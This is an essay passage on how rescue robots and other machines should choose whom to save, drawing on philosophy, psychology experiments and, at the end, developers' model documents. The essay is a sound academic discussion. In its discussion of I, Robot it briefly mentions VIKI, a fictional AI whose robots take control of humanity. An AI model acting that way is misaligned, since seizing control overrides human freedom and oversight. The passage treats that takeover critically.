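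The case for rules is stronger where people depend on knowing what a machine will do. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) argues that self-driving cars should behave like good drivers who follow the rules predictably, and that designers must settle the general rules when they build the car, because no human makes decisions while it drives. Predictability could also help at the river. A lifeguard who knew that the robot would go to the person with better odds could swim straight to the girl, rather than guess and risk joining the robot at Spooner's car.

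The charge is still strong when someone can intervene in a single case. A remote operator who is certain that no other robot is near would do more good by sending the robot across the boundary, without much reducing the rule's value to the whole fleet. Hooker allows people to break rules to prevent disaster, but according to *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, he doesn't explain precisely how this fits his theory. A designer who wants the same exception has to define "disaster" in code or let a human decide.

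Rules chosen for a world in which everyone follows them can also fail when some people don't. In an example of Hooker's, ten people fall off a ship and ten people on deck could each throw one lifejacket. If only one person on deck helps, and follows a rule of throwing one lifejacket each, nine people in the water get none. A company can make all its own robots follow a rule, but it can't control other companies' robots or human bystanders. Its program should therefore make each robot check what the others are doing.

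### Whether the girl would have agreed

Defenders of a better-odds rule can argue that the girl, like the town buying a rescue robot, had reason to accept the rule beforehand. If she considered only her chance of survival, the rule would benefit her as long as she expected to be the stronger victim in more than about 20% of such accidents. She might give more weight to accidents in childhood, when she would have more years to lose. If she counted 70 years lost by dying as the weaker victim and 40 by dying as the stronger, the threshold would rise to about 30%. Most children could still expect to benefit from the rule at that threshold.

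A program can be a good bet for people who never agreed to it. The girl was never asked, and on the way to the river she would have had good reason to refuse. Her parents might also have refused, on their own behalf as well as hers. Many adults would give up some of their own chance of survival so that robots would save children first, and Spooner shouted for the robot to save the girl. If everyone in a town felt this way, advance agreement would support a children-first program, even though the program would save fewer people.

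Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand gives an act some justification. They take no position on whether this is always enough, and some of the cases they cite suggest it isn't. A town might save lives overall by fitting ambulances with brakes that won't engage for a pedestrian when more patients would die if the ambulance stopped. It might save more by letting a machine pick healthy people and kill them for their organs. Each resident could have better odds of survival under either program, yet most people would find the second abhorrent. A better-odds rescue program needs less justification than these because it leaves someone behind but kills nobody.

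Like Taurek's southerners, people who always have the worse odds can reject the appeal to everyone's interests. The patients in the Medical Robot case all start with the same risk, and the drug lowers it equally for each. Suppose instead that one resident in ten has a lifelong condition that limits their chance of surviving a rescue to 11%, while everyone else has a 45% chance. In each of 1,000 accidents, two residents picked at random fall into the river. Anyone left behind drowns, and under both rules the robot tosses a coin when the two residents have equal odds.

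| Rule | Survivors among 200 people with the condition | Survivors among 1,800 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better odds first | 1 | 446 | 447 |
| Coin toss in every accident | 11 | 405 | 416 |

The "better odds first" rule saves about 31 more people, but it cuts the survival rate of people with the condition from 5.5% to about 0.6%. Someone who didn't know whether they had the condition would still choose the rule, because it would raise their overall chance of surviving an accident from 20.8% to 22.3%. But people with the condition know they have it, and they only lose under this rule.

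The town could adopt the rule anyway and spend money on equipment that improves these residents' odds. But it couldn't defend the rule to them as being in their interest. It would have to argue that 41 more survivors among the other residents justify ten fewer among these.

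## Moral intuition as a standard

Suppose the town adopts the better-odds rule and its robot leaves a child in the river. Residents may accept every argument for the rule and still feel that the robot should have gone to the child. People who appeal to a moral intuition like this one could mean that intuitions are evidence about what is right, that a life-or-death choice is right only if it comes from human moral responsiveness, or that a machine should reproduce people's intuitions. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others, and Spooner's complaint is stronger under some than under others.

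### Intuitions as evidence

The philosopher W. D. Ross defended intuitions as evidence in 1930. He thought people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them, and that no formula ranks them when they conflict. A person has to study the situation and judge which duty matters more. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, quote his view that the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, just as observations are the data of a natural science.

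Ross thought people should give up a moral conviction if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better, much as they dismiss an optical illusion because other observations contradict it. But he would not give one up merely because a theory implied that it was false.

On this view, Spooner's intuition counts against the better-odds rule, but it is only one observation. Many people also have the intuition that a rescuer should go where help is most likely to work. Someone who has both intuitions can test them by changing the odds. If Spooner would still choose the girl at 1% against 99%, he is ignoring the odds, which almost everyone thinks matter. If he would change his mind between 11% and 1%, he is weighing her odds and disagrees with the robot only about how much they count.

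The psychologist Joshua Greene doubts that some moral intuitions are good evidence. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Fast emotional responses, like the automatic settings, work well in the situations that evolution, culture or experience shaped them for. In an unfamiliar situation they would be reliable only by luck, so people should rely more on slow reasoning. He also points to the footbridge case, in which people object more to pushing the man by hand than to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. On reflection, few people think that using muscle power makes a killing worse. If the intuition against pushing depends partly on muscle power, it is weaker evidence for a rule against using people. Greene distrusts many other intuitions that deontologists rely on, and thinks this helps the case for consequentialism.

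In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the psychology contributes little to an earlier version of this argument. An experiment can show that people respond to muscle power, but not that muscle power is morally irrelevant, which people know by intuition if they know it at all. Greene therefore has to use some intuitions to discredit others, which is close to what Ross recommended. Consequentialists can't discard all intuitions either, since many of them believe that everyone's welfare counts equally because it seems plainly true. Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but thinks one that almost nobody disputes is enough.

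Greene's challenge has some force in the river case. Ordinary life doesn't prepare people to compare a 45% chance of survival with an 11% chance in a few seconds, and the urge to protect a child might be just as strong if her chance were 1%. But the girl's age is less obviously irrelevant than muscle power. Spooner's intuition is therefore a reason to ask whether children have a stronger claim to rescue, though it is poor evidence that an 11% chance is "more than enough".

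### One thought too many

Grau reads Spooner as objecting to the calculation itself, whatever it included, rather than offering evidence about the girl's claim. On this reading, a person would have gone to the girl without stopping to think, and the robot's willingness to compare the two people showed a kind of moral blindness. Grau finds support in a later scene, where Spooner orders another robot, Sonny, to save the scientist Susan Calvin. Sonny is about to help him defeat VIKI, the central computer whose robots are taking control of humanity, but Spooner again wants a robot to save the person in front of it and set aside the greater good.

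Grau connects this attitude with an objection to utilitarianism by Bernard Williams. In Williams's example, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian may be able to justify saving the wife, for instance because the world goes better when spouses look after each other. Williams answered that a man who needs this justification has "one thought too many". His wife might hope that his only thought would be that she was his wife, and not also that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations.

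A utilitarian could reply that the husband needn't think about utility, because the standard that makes an act right need not be the method people use to decide. Grau doesn't think this answers Williams. The husband may still act on love alone only because an impartial calculation permits it, and Williams found that justification itself troubling. People build their lives around particular attachments and projects. A theory under which these matter only as far as they serve the general good threatens what Williams called a person's integrity.

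Grau considers this a powerful objection when the agent is human but doubts that it applies to a robot. Designers can largely decide whether a robot has projects and commitments of its own. If it has none, it gives up nothing by being impartial. He adds that it might be wrong to build a robot that needed a meaningful life and then make it set that life aside whenever the calculation required it to.

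The objection would apply poorly to the river case even if the rescuer were human. The girl was a stranger to both the robot and Spooner, so neither had an attachment to her that the calculation could override. A human passer-by who could reach only one car would also need some way to choose, and comparing the odds is not obviously one thought too many.

Williams's example also contains a second complaint, from the wife, who hopes for something from her husband. A robot's lack of feelings doesn't always make such hopes unreasonable. Parents who buy a robot to look after their daughter may expect it to go to her before a stranger, and she may come to expect it too. That would be a reason to give a household robot special obligations, but it doesn't apply to the robot at the river, which was only passing.

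Grau argues that objections on behalf of the people affected remain however designers build the robot. Adding up benefits ignores the separateness of persons whoever does it, so a robot that killed one patient for organs to save five would violate that patient's rights just as a surgeon would. To save the species, VIKI also harms some humans and takes away their freedom, and the film gives no reason to think that its forecast of human self-destruction is wrong. Grau concludes that Spooner may have had bad reasons for rejecting utilitarian robots, but that good ones exist. Those reasons count against VIKI's takeover but give much less support to Spooner's complaint about the river, where the robot took nothing from the girl to save him.

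### Acting for the right reasons

Someone could set aside Williams's point about attachments and still think the robot lacked something a rescuer needs, which Eggert calls moral receptiveness. A morally receptive agent perceives certain features of a situation as moral ones, for example that leaving someone behind is a loss to that person. It can also reason about how these features bear on each other, even in unfamiliar situations. And it cares about getting the decision right and is troubled by the thought of getting it wrong.

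A robot could follow a perfect moral rulebook without any receptiveness. Eggert compares it to a person shut in a room who answers moral questions by looking up the answers. She finds such a machine unsatisfying because she thinks some decisions ought to be difficult, and that the difficulty is part of taking them seriously. In her view, receptiveness matters when a judge sentences someone, but not when a machine sorts recycling.

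Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they faulted existing objections for tending to rely on defects that engineers might repair, such as poor targeting, and for counting equally against driverless cars. Purves and his colleagues wanted an objection that would hold even if the weapons chose as well as soldiers do. They argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, because acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as a belief that something counts in favour of the act, and machines have no such attitudes.

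Purves and his colleagues support the argument with two imaginary soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and enlists so that he can kill its members legally. He fights in a just war and kills only enemy combatants. The other is a sociopath who obeys all the rules of war but is unmoved by the harm he causes. Both might kill exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed, yet most people would be uneasy about sending them to fight. Purves and his colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons is similar to sending such soldiers.

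*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real armies don't consist of ideal soldiers. A machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The same argument applies to rescuers. A human at the river might have passed over the girl out of racial hatred. A robot couldn't have that motive, although biased data could lead it to the same choice.

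Philosophers also dispute whether a machine can have the right reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity with no inner experience could still act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. Beliefs, for example, don't seem to require feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems meet these conditions. But if the argument is sound, the limit that Purves and his colleagues describe applies only to some machines, and better ones might overcome it.

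### A wrong choice or a wrong delegation

Even if the robot lacked the right reasons, it is unclear what was wrong with the rescue. John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does what is morally right, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. Purves and his colleagues draw on a stricter tradition in the ethics of war, in which acting rightly requires a right intention. By that standard, a robot without the right reasons would also have done wrong by saving the girl, or by pulling a lone swimmer from a river, though hardly anyone would want it to leave the swimmer there.

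The lack of a reason is more plausible as an objection to letting machines decide. Purves and his colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* describes their conclusion more strongly, as a claim that deploying such weapons would be impermissible even if they decided as well as humans.

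In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka develops the objection to delegation for judges, doctors and citizens, arguing that handing some high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people's dignity even if every decision is correct. She holds that a defendant facing life in prison, or a patient about to lose a life-saving treatment, is entitled to a decision by someone who understands what the decision means for that particular person and takes responsibility for it. She doubts that human sign-off is enough, because supervisors have reasons not to override a machine and may simply take the blame when it fails.

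Her argument depends on relationships that already exist, such as a doctor's duty to a patient, and she sets aside self-driving cars and weapons partly because their decisions leave people so little time. The river case is closer to those, because no lifeguard was on duty and refusing to delegate would have meant letting both people drown.

Susienka's concern applies much better to the British liver scheme. A surgeon decides whether to accept a liver for the patient at the top of the list, but nobody looks at the patient in second place and decides that this person should go without. A hospital could meet part of the concern by having a doctor review the ranking and explain it to the patients who don't get the liver. That would take time, and a donated liver can't wait long. Someone who wanted a human to make the ranking as well would have to say how many extra deaths on the waiting list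 they would accept for it.

### Teaching a machine people's intuitions

The third view is that a machine should do what people intuitively think is right. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested in 2005 that a household robot could search the web for opinions about what people do and how they feel about it, then follow the majority. They thought imitating millions of people might be safer than obeying a few ethicists.

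Imitating people could make a robot more predictable and more acceptable to those around it, but it wouldn't make the robot's choices right. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who wrote that having a preference for killing or sparing someone "doesn't make it moral", even if millions share it. If most people would save the girl, a designer still needs another premise to conclude that the robot should save her, such as that the majority is usually right or that people are entitled to govern the machines they pay for. Donaldson and his coauthors want designers to combine observation of people with ethical reasoning, so that they don't try to derive an "ought" from an "is".

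Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, gives a different reason for not copying human psychology. He thinks moral feelings evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and that engineers should solve the cooperation problem directly. He proposes the maximin principle, adapted from Rawls, which favours the option whose worst-off person does best. At the river, the worst-off person is the one left behind, whose chance of survival is zero either way, so maximin alone produces a tie. If the robot broke the tie by comparing the better-off person under each option, it would go to Spooner, since 45% is more than 11%.

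Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, doubt that ordinary people are the best judges of ethical dilemmas, so their program learns from cases on which ethicists agree. It starts with a few duties and scores each option from +2 to −2 on how far it satisfies or violates each duty. It then looks for a principle that reproduces the ethicists' verdicts.

In one of Hooker and Kim's cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable if taken on time. A care system can either notify the patient's overseer or not, and neither option does any harm. Hooker and Kim set out the scores for the two options in a table, with the difference between them in the last row.

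| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Don't notify minus notify | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The Andersons accept the ethicists' judgment that not notifying is right. The case therefore gives the program a positive example, (0, −2, 4), and a negative example with the signs reversed, (0, 2, −4). The program begins with the hypothesis that every option is preferable to every other, and adds conditions until the hypothesis covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. After this case alone, "prefer an option that is at least three points better on autonomy" would be enough to separate the two examples. The program would have to revise that condition after other cases, because a patient's refusal can also do serious harm.

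The method worked in a small test on a similar dilemma, in which a health worker must either accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade them. The program learned from four cases and then gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the other 14. Its principle was to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The Andersons say nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements.

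Programming the rescue robot this way would require ethicists to agree on verdicts for many pairs of victims with different ages and chances of survival. They would probably agree about a child with a 44% chance and a man with 45%, or a child with 1% and a man with 99%. The program could learn from these cases, but it would have to guess where between them the verdict changes. For dilemmas that divide ethicists, the Andersons would rather not let machines choose. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice, and the worst one available at the river.

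### A method without intuitions

Hooker (not the rule consequentialist) and Kim do not want machines to learn from intuitions at all. They argue that intuitions vary with irrelevant details and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists live by their own beliefs. They also find it odd to build machines to reduce human error and then train them on human intuition.

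The most specific objection is to scoring benefits and violations of autonomy as numbers. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule this out. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. But the wrong to the manager doesn't seem to depend on how many people profit from it.

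In place of scores, they test the reasons for an action. A person who acts for certain reasons must accept that the same reasons would justify anyone else in doing the same. An action passes the test only if the person can rationally believe that it would still be possible, for those reasons, if everyone who had them acted on them. Take a customer, *a*, who steals a watch because he wants one (C₁) and can get away with it (C₂). Writing A for the theft, the test is

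◇P( C₁(*a*) ∧ C₂(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*( C₁(*x*) ∧ C₂(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*) ) )

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The last part of the formula describes a world in which everyone who wants a watch and could get away with stealing one steals one. In that world shops would lock up their watches, so C₂ would no longer be true of *a*. He can't rationally believe the whole formula, so the theft fails the test.

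Two further principles complete the method. An action must not interfere with other people's plans without their informed consent. Among the actions that pass this test and the earlier one, the agent should choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most utility.

This method gives a different answer in the medicine case. Hooker and Kim hold that notifying the overseer does not violate the patient's autonomy, because the patient's wish for privacy is a preference and not a plan of action. Notifying is also likely to do the patient some good, so the system should notify. But if the overseer would respond by taking away privileges that the patient planned to use, the system would need informed consent to notify.

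Hooker and Kim may still rely on intuition more than they hope. Their test depends on describing a person's reasons correctly. An ambulance driver who turns on the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss could pass it, since few drivers are ever in that exact position. They reply that his real reason is the more general one of wanting to be on time, which fails the test. That seems right, but someone has to judge which description is correct. Their example of the manager also persuades largely because framing her seems wrong to readers before they have considered any theory.

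At the river, the rule of rescuing the person with the better odds passes the first test, because rescuers could go on following it if everyone did. The rule of rescuing the child first passes for the same reason. Spooner's shout doesn't change this, because telling a robot what to do expresses a preference, much like the patient's. It might be different if he had a settled plan to stay in the car and fought the robot off. Since both rules pass, the robot must pick the one with more utility, which Hooker and Kim define as whatever the agent values as an end in itself. They treat the programmer as the agent, so the programmer still has to decide whether to count lives, years of life or a family's grief.

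## How people judge machines that choose whom to save

A programmer who can't decide what a rescue robot should consider might ask what the public would accept. Psychologists study this by giving people the same story with either a human or a machine making the choice. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) open with Spooner's rescue and ask which moral standards would keep people from distrusting robots as he does. They ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a public web survey that drew about 19,000 people.

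### One fisherman or two drunk boaters

In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water, and the boaters and the fisherman drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two boaters, but not all three. Saving the boaters would save more lives, but they caused the crash.

The lifeguard never has the option of doing nothing. In a standard trolley case, by contrast, refusing to kill means doing nothing, so people who approve of the refusal may simply prefer inaction. They may also tolerate inaction more in a human than in a robot, because a robot that stands by in an emergency makes them question the decision to use it.

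In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults each read one version of the story and rated the decision on five seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged. When the lifeguard was a robot, saving the fisherman scored 1.01 points (0.60 standard deviations) higher than saving the boaters. With a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points, which could easily have been chance.

Two more experiments tested whether people judged the robot differently depending on how human it seemed. In the first, with 186 participants, the robot was either an android that could think for itself or a drone that only followed its programming. Participants disapproved more when the android saved the boaters than when the drone or the human did. In the second, with 266 new participants, the android only followed its programming and the drone could think for itself. These participants disapproved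 of both robots for saving the boaters. A human-like body or a human-like mind may therefore be enough to make people judge a robot more strictly.

In another experiment, with 446 participants, only one boater was in the water, so either choice saved one life. Participants strongly preferred saving the fisherman and judged robots and humans similarly. The boater's apparent wealth made only a small difference.

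In the web survey, which the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio hosted, respondents rated how acceptable it was for a robot to save the fisherman or the drunk boaters. Saving the fisherman averaged 6.3 out of 7 and saving the drunk boaters 2.9. When a motor failure had caused the crash, the averages were 4.9 for the fisherman and 5.1 for the boaters. Respondents judged only a robot, so the survey can't show whether people would have judged a human lifeguard differently.

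### When the fisherman is drunk

Three larger experiments varied who had been drinking. Each participant judged both possible rescues, carried out by either an android or a human. For the rescue that participants liked less in each situation, the table shows how far the android's acceptability rating fell below the human's, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Who was drunk | Less acceptable rescue | Gap, English speakers | Gap, Czech speakers |
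|---|---|---|---|
| The two boaters | Saving the boaters | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| The fisherman | Saving the fisherman | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Everyone or nobody | Saving the fisherman | 0.49 | Not tested |

The first row weakens the result of the first experiment. The 912 English speakers objected to saving the drunk boaters about as much when a human did it as when an android did, and the gap of 0.06 points is well within chance. The 811 Czech participants judged the android more harshly, but by a small margin of 0.14 standard deviations. The result may have changed because these participants saw both rescues, which could have made them notice the fisherman's innocence whoever the lifeguard was.

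The last row comes from an experiment with 915 participants in which the two parties were equally innocent or equally at fault. People preferred saving two lives to saving one. Sundvall and colleagues had predicted this because participants could no longer favour the smaller number on grounds of innocence. The result suggests that participants who favoured the sober fisherman in the earlier experiments wanted to protect him more than they wanted to punish the boaters. If people had mainly wanted to punish drunkenness, participants in this experiment would have preferred to leave two drunk people in the water rather than one.

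Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot more harshly than a human for breaking the most obvious moral norm in a situation, but judge the two about equally for following it. In their combined experiments, participants rated the robot 0.29 standard deviations lower than the human for saving the guilty, but only 0.06 lower for saving the innocent, a difference that could be due to chance.

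This conclusion is hard to use for prediction because it requires knowing beforehand which norm people will find most obvious. In the last experiment, the researchers expected the worst ratings to go to an android that saved a drunk fisherman instead of two drunk boaters, but participants thought it was worse to save a sober fisherman instead of two sober boaters.

The river rescue has the same difficulty. If people care most about putting children first, they should judge the robot more harshly than a human lifeguard for saving Spooner, but if they care most about the odds, they should judge it more harshly for saving the girl. The experiments don't show which is more likely because none of them varied the victims' chances of survival.

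### Why people might expect more of robots

Sundvall and colleagues offer several explanations but didn't test them. People may expect a robot to choose rationally because it has no emotions. They may also sympathise with a human facing a terrible choice, or give the human credit for risking their own life in the water. In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Sundvall suggests that people may see a bad decision as an understandable lapse in a human but as a programming error in a robot.

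The results of the lifeguard experiments don't seem to come from a general aversion to machines making moral decisions, although that would be a simpler explanation. Such an aversion would lower robots' ratings for good choices as well as bad ones, but robots and humans received nearly the same ratings for saving the innocent. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray did report in 2018 that people generally considered robots less suitable than humans to make moral decisions, whatever the decision or its outcome, so people can apparently object to letting a machine decide and still accept its decision.

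### Doing nothing in a coal mine

The lifeguard results seem to contradict an influential experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), who adapted the trolley problem to a coal mine. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot sees a train with failed brakes carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there, who is wearing a headset and can't hear the train.

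Malle and colleagues asked participants to rate separately how wrong the decision was and how much blame the agent deserved. According to Sundvall and colleagues, participants thought it was more wrong for the human to switch the train than to do nothing, but more wrong for the robot to do nothing than to switch it. They also blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot equally for either decision.

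People can therefore want a robot to save the larger number without blaming it more when it doesn't. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) blur this distinction in *How Humans Judge Machines* when they describe the result as people blaming robots for not acting. They repeated the experiment with 200 people and the original questions, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. A later version, in which the person on the track was the agent's relative, produced a stronger effect.

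The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the mine experiments, saving the larger number means killing someone who was in no danger, and the alternative is to do nothing. In the lifeguard experiments, the choice is between rescuing one person and rescuing two, and one side may be guilty. When Sundvall and colleagues removed the difference in guilt, people judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving the smaller number, which is close to what Malle and colleagues found for wrongness. The lifeguard experiments therefore show that guilt can matter more than numbers when the choice is between one life and two, not that people want robots to ignore numbers.

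### The same gamble with different results

Hidalgo and colleagues tested how much people's judgements depend on luck, which neither experiment does. The test was one of dozens of comparisons in their book, which drew on 5,904 people in the United States. In the scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. Either option saves 5,000 people on average.

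Separate groups of 150 to 200 people judged each version of the story. When the decision-maker gambled on saving everyone and failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and thought the politician's decision more moral. They also rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful, although the same disaster followed in both versions. When the gamble succeeded, they still rated the politician more favourably. When the decision-maker chose to save half the town for certain, they judged the two almost equally. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

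Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see the politician who fails as someone who tried to do the right thing, and the algorithm that fails as a defective system. Participants also rated the algorithm lower than the politician after a success, which is harder to explain if people judge machines only by results. They thought the successful politician had acted more intentionally, so they may have given the politician extra credit for meaning to save everyone.

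Similarly, people rated a driver more favourably than a driverless car when each swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian. But they condemned humans more than machines in some other cases, such as discrimination in hiring and admissions.

### How much intention counts

Hidalgo and colleagues summarise their findings as a general principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They drew this principle from a statistical model, fitted to more than 27,000 individual responses, of how wrong people thought an action was:

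W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + a constant

Here W is wrongness, H is perceived harm and I is perceived intention, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last coefficient, B₃, measures how much harm and intention strengthen each other's effect. One version of the model gave these values:

| Agent | Harm (B₁) | Intention (B₂) | Harm × intention (B₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

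Harm counts more against machines than against humans when an action seems almost accidental, but not when it is clearly deliberate. With intention at 0.1, going from no harm to extreme harm raises wrongness by about 0.38 for a machine and 0.23 for a human. For a fully intentional action, the increases are 0.65 and 0.70.

Intention affects how people judge machines, but less than it affects how they judge humans. In the model, going from no intention to full intention at the highest level of harm raises judged wrongness by 0.35 for a human and about 0.14 for a machine. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* presents intent as irrelevant to how people judge machines, and the principle is too simple if it means that.

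Hidalgo and colleagues also make what they call a "heroic assumption" by treating perceived harm and intention as inputs to the model, although both depend partly on whether participants were reading about a human or a machine. The coefficients show which ratings tend to go together, not what causes people to condemn an action. The tsunami experiment is better evidence of how luck affects people's judgments, because the researchers varied the result while keeping the choice the same.

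### Machines that seem able to plan

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) investigated whether the difference depends on the kind of mind people think a machine has. They used 625 valid responses from people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The machines were described with different levels of agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Participants then rated Alice's actions in nine stories, including the failed tsunami rescue.

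People judged the machine more like a human when it was described as having more agency, but describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect. The researchers' formulas give the following wrongness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for an accident and a deliberate act. Perceived harm is 0.8 in both cases, while perceived intention is 0.2 in the accident and 0.9 in the deliberate act.

| Alice | Serious accident | Deliberate serious harm |
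|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.55 | 0.70 |

More agency made people more forgiving of the machine after an accident but less forgiving after deliberate harm. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out effects that weren't statistically reliable, and the full model explained about 28% of the variation in ratings of the machines.

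The pattern may explain part of an apparent conflict with the lifeguard experiments, where people judged robots more harshly for saving the boaters if the robots could think for themselves. Leaving someone in the water is a deliberate choice, so the right-hand column is the better comparison, and there too a machine with high agency scores worse than one with low agency. But Zhang and colleagues found that people judged the human most harshly for deliberate harm, whereas the human lifeguard got the mildest judgements. This may be because their stories included plagiarism and biased pay rises, and people can sympathise more easily with a lifeguard who has to leave somebody behind.

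Evidence on whether a robot's appearance affects people's judgments is also mixed. Sundvall and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Malle's group in which people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human in a trolley case. In trolley experiments by Sundvall's own group, people rated robots with human-like faces worse than both humans and plainer robots. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the researchers depicted the robots differently, or because one group asked about blame and the other about morality.

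### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine had a much larger sample than any of these studies. The website asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when it had to kill one of two groups. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, and reported the results in 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Sundvall and colleagues note that people wanted the car to save the larger number even if its own passengers died.

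Some preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups according to how people there answered. The Eastern group included many Asian countries, and the Southern group much of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group than in the other two. A company that programmed rescue robots to follow local opinion might therefore have to give the same child a different priority in different countries.

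The sample is large but not representative, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, male and university-educated. The other studies have similar limits. Some of Sundvall's participants came from student mailing lists and a library in Helsinki, and all of Hidalgo's lived in the United States.

The survey gives Spooner some support, since it shows that many people want a machine to favour the young. But its respondents knew for certain who would live and who would die under each choice. Someone who would spare a child there might still send a robot to an adult with a 45% chance of survival instead of a child with 11%. The survey also had no human drivers for comparison, so it can't show whether people hold machines to a different standard.

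### What public judgements are evidence of

These results are most useful for predicting what people will accept. According to the University of Helsinki release, strict standards could slow the adoption of automated decision-making. Hidalgo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that people reject because they react so strongly to its mistakes, even though it is more accurate than doctors. Even a designer who cares only about saving lives therefore has reason to consider such reactions.

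With the odds at the river, the better-odds rule saves 450 people in 1,000 accidents and the children-first rule saves 110. Children-first robots would still save more lives overall if every town accepted them, public anger kept better-odds robots out of more than about 76% of towns, and nobody else could rescue the victims. But a low rating in a questionnaire doesn't mean a town would refuse the robot, so a designer would need to know how people actually vote and spend.

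The results are much weaker evidence of what is right. Hidalgo and colleagues state that how people judge machines is not a moral guide. A majority's intuitions may deserve some weight, but the tsunami experiment shows that people can judge the same gamble differently depending on whether a person or a machine took it.

It may sometimes be fair to demand more of a robot than of a person. A lifeguard who jumps into cold water risks drowning, for example, and a robot doesn't. The experiments can show that people judge the two differently, but anyone who thinks this difference is justified still has to explain why the lifeguard's risk should affect which victim gets saved.

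## What language models choose and how their choices are assessed

The British liver score is a published formula, and the robot in the film compares two percentages, but a language model's standard is much harder to find. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it with further examples and ratings of its answers. The model will usually answer if someone asks it whom to save, but no programmer has written down the value of a year of life or a rule about children, so researchers have to infer the standard from the answers.

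### What developers write down

Developers publish documents about how their models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it also sets a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These resemble the constraints that deontologists defend, because they forbid Claude to take part in an attack but don't require it to prevent attacks by any available means. Anthropic's reasons for them are partly practical, since fixed rules are more predictable and it is harder to argue a model out of them. On other moral questions, Anthropic wants Claude to remain uncertain between ethical theories and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

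OpenAI's Model Spec relies on a chain of command in which OpenAI's highest-level rules override a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions override a user's. Some provisions are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users may change. A hospital that built a triage tool on a model that follows the Spec could therefore supply much of the standard the tool applies.

Neither document has a rule for choosing between two people who need rescue. Even if one did, training might not produce a model that followed it, so someone would still have to test the model.

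### Reasons before and after the answer

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the reasons models give as well as their choices. They wrote 640 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. Each dilemma had two groups of one to five people, who differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. In one condition, models reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other they chose first and then explained.

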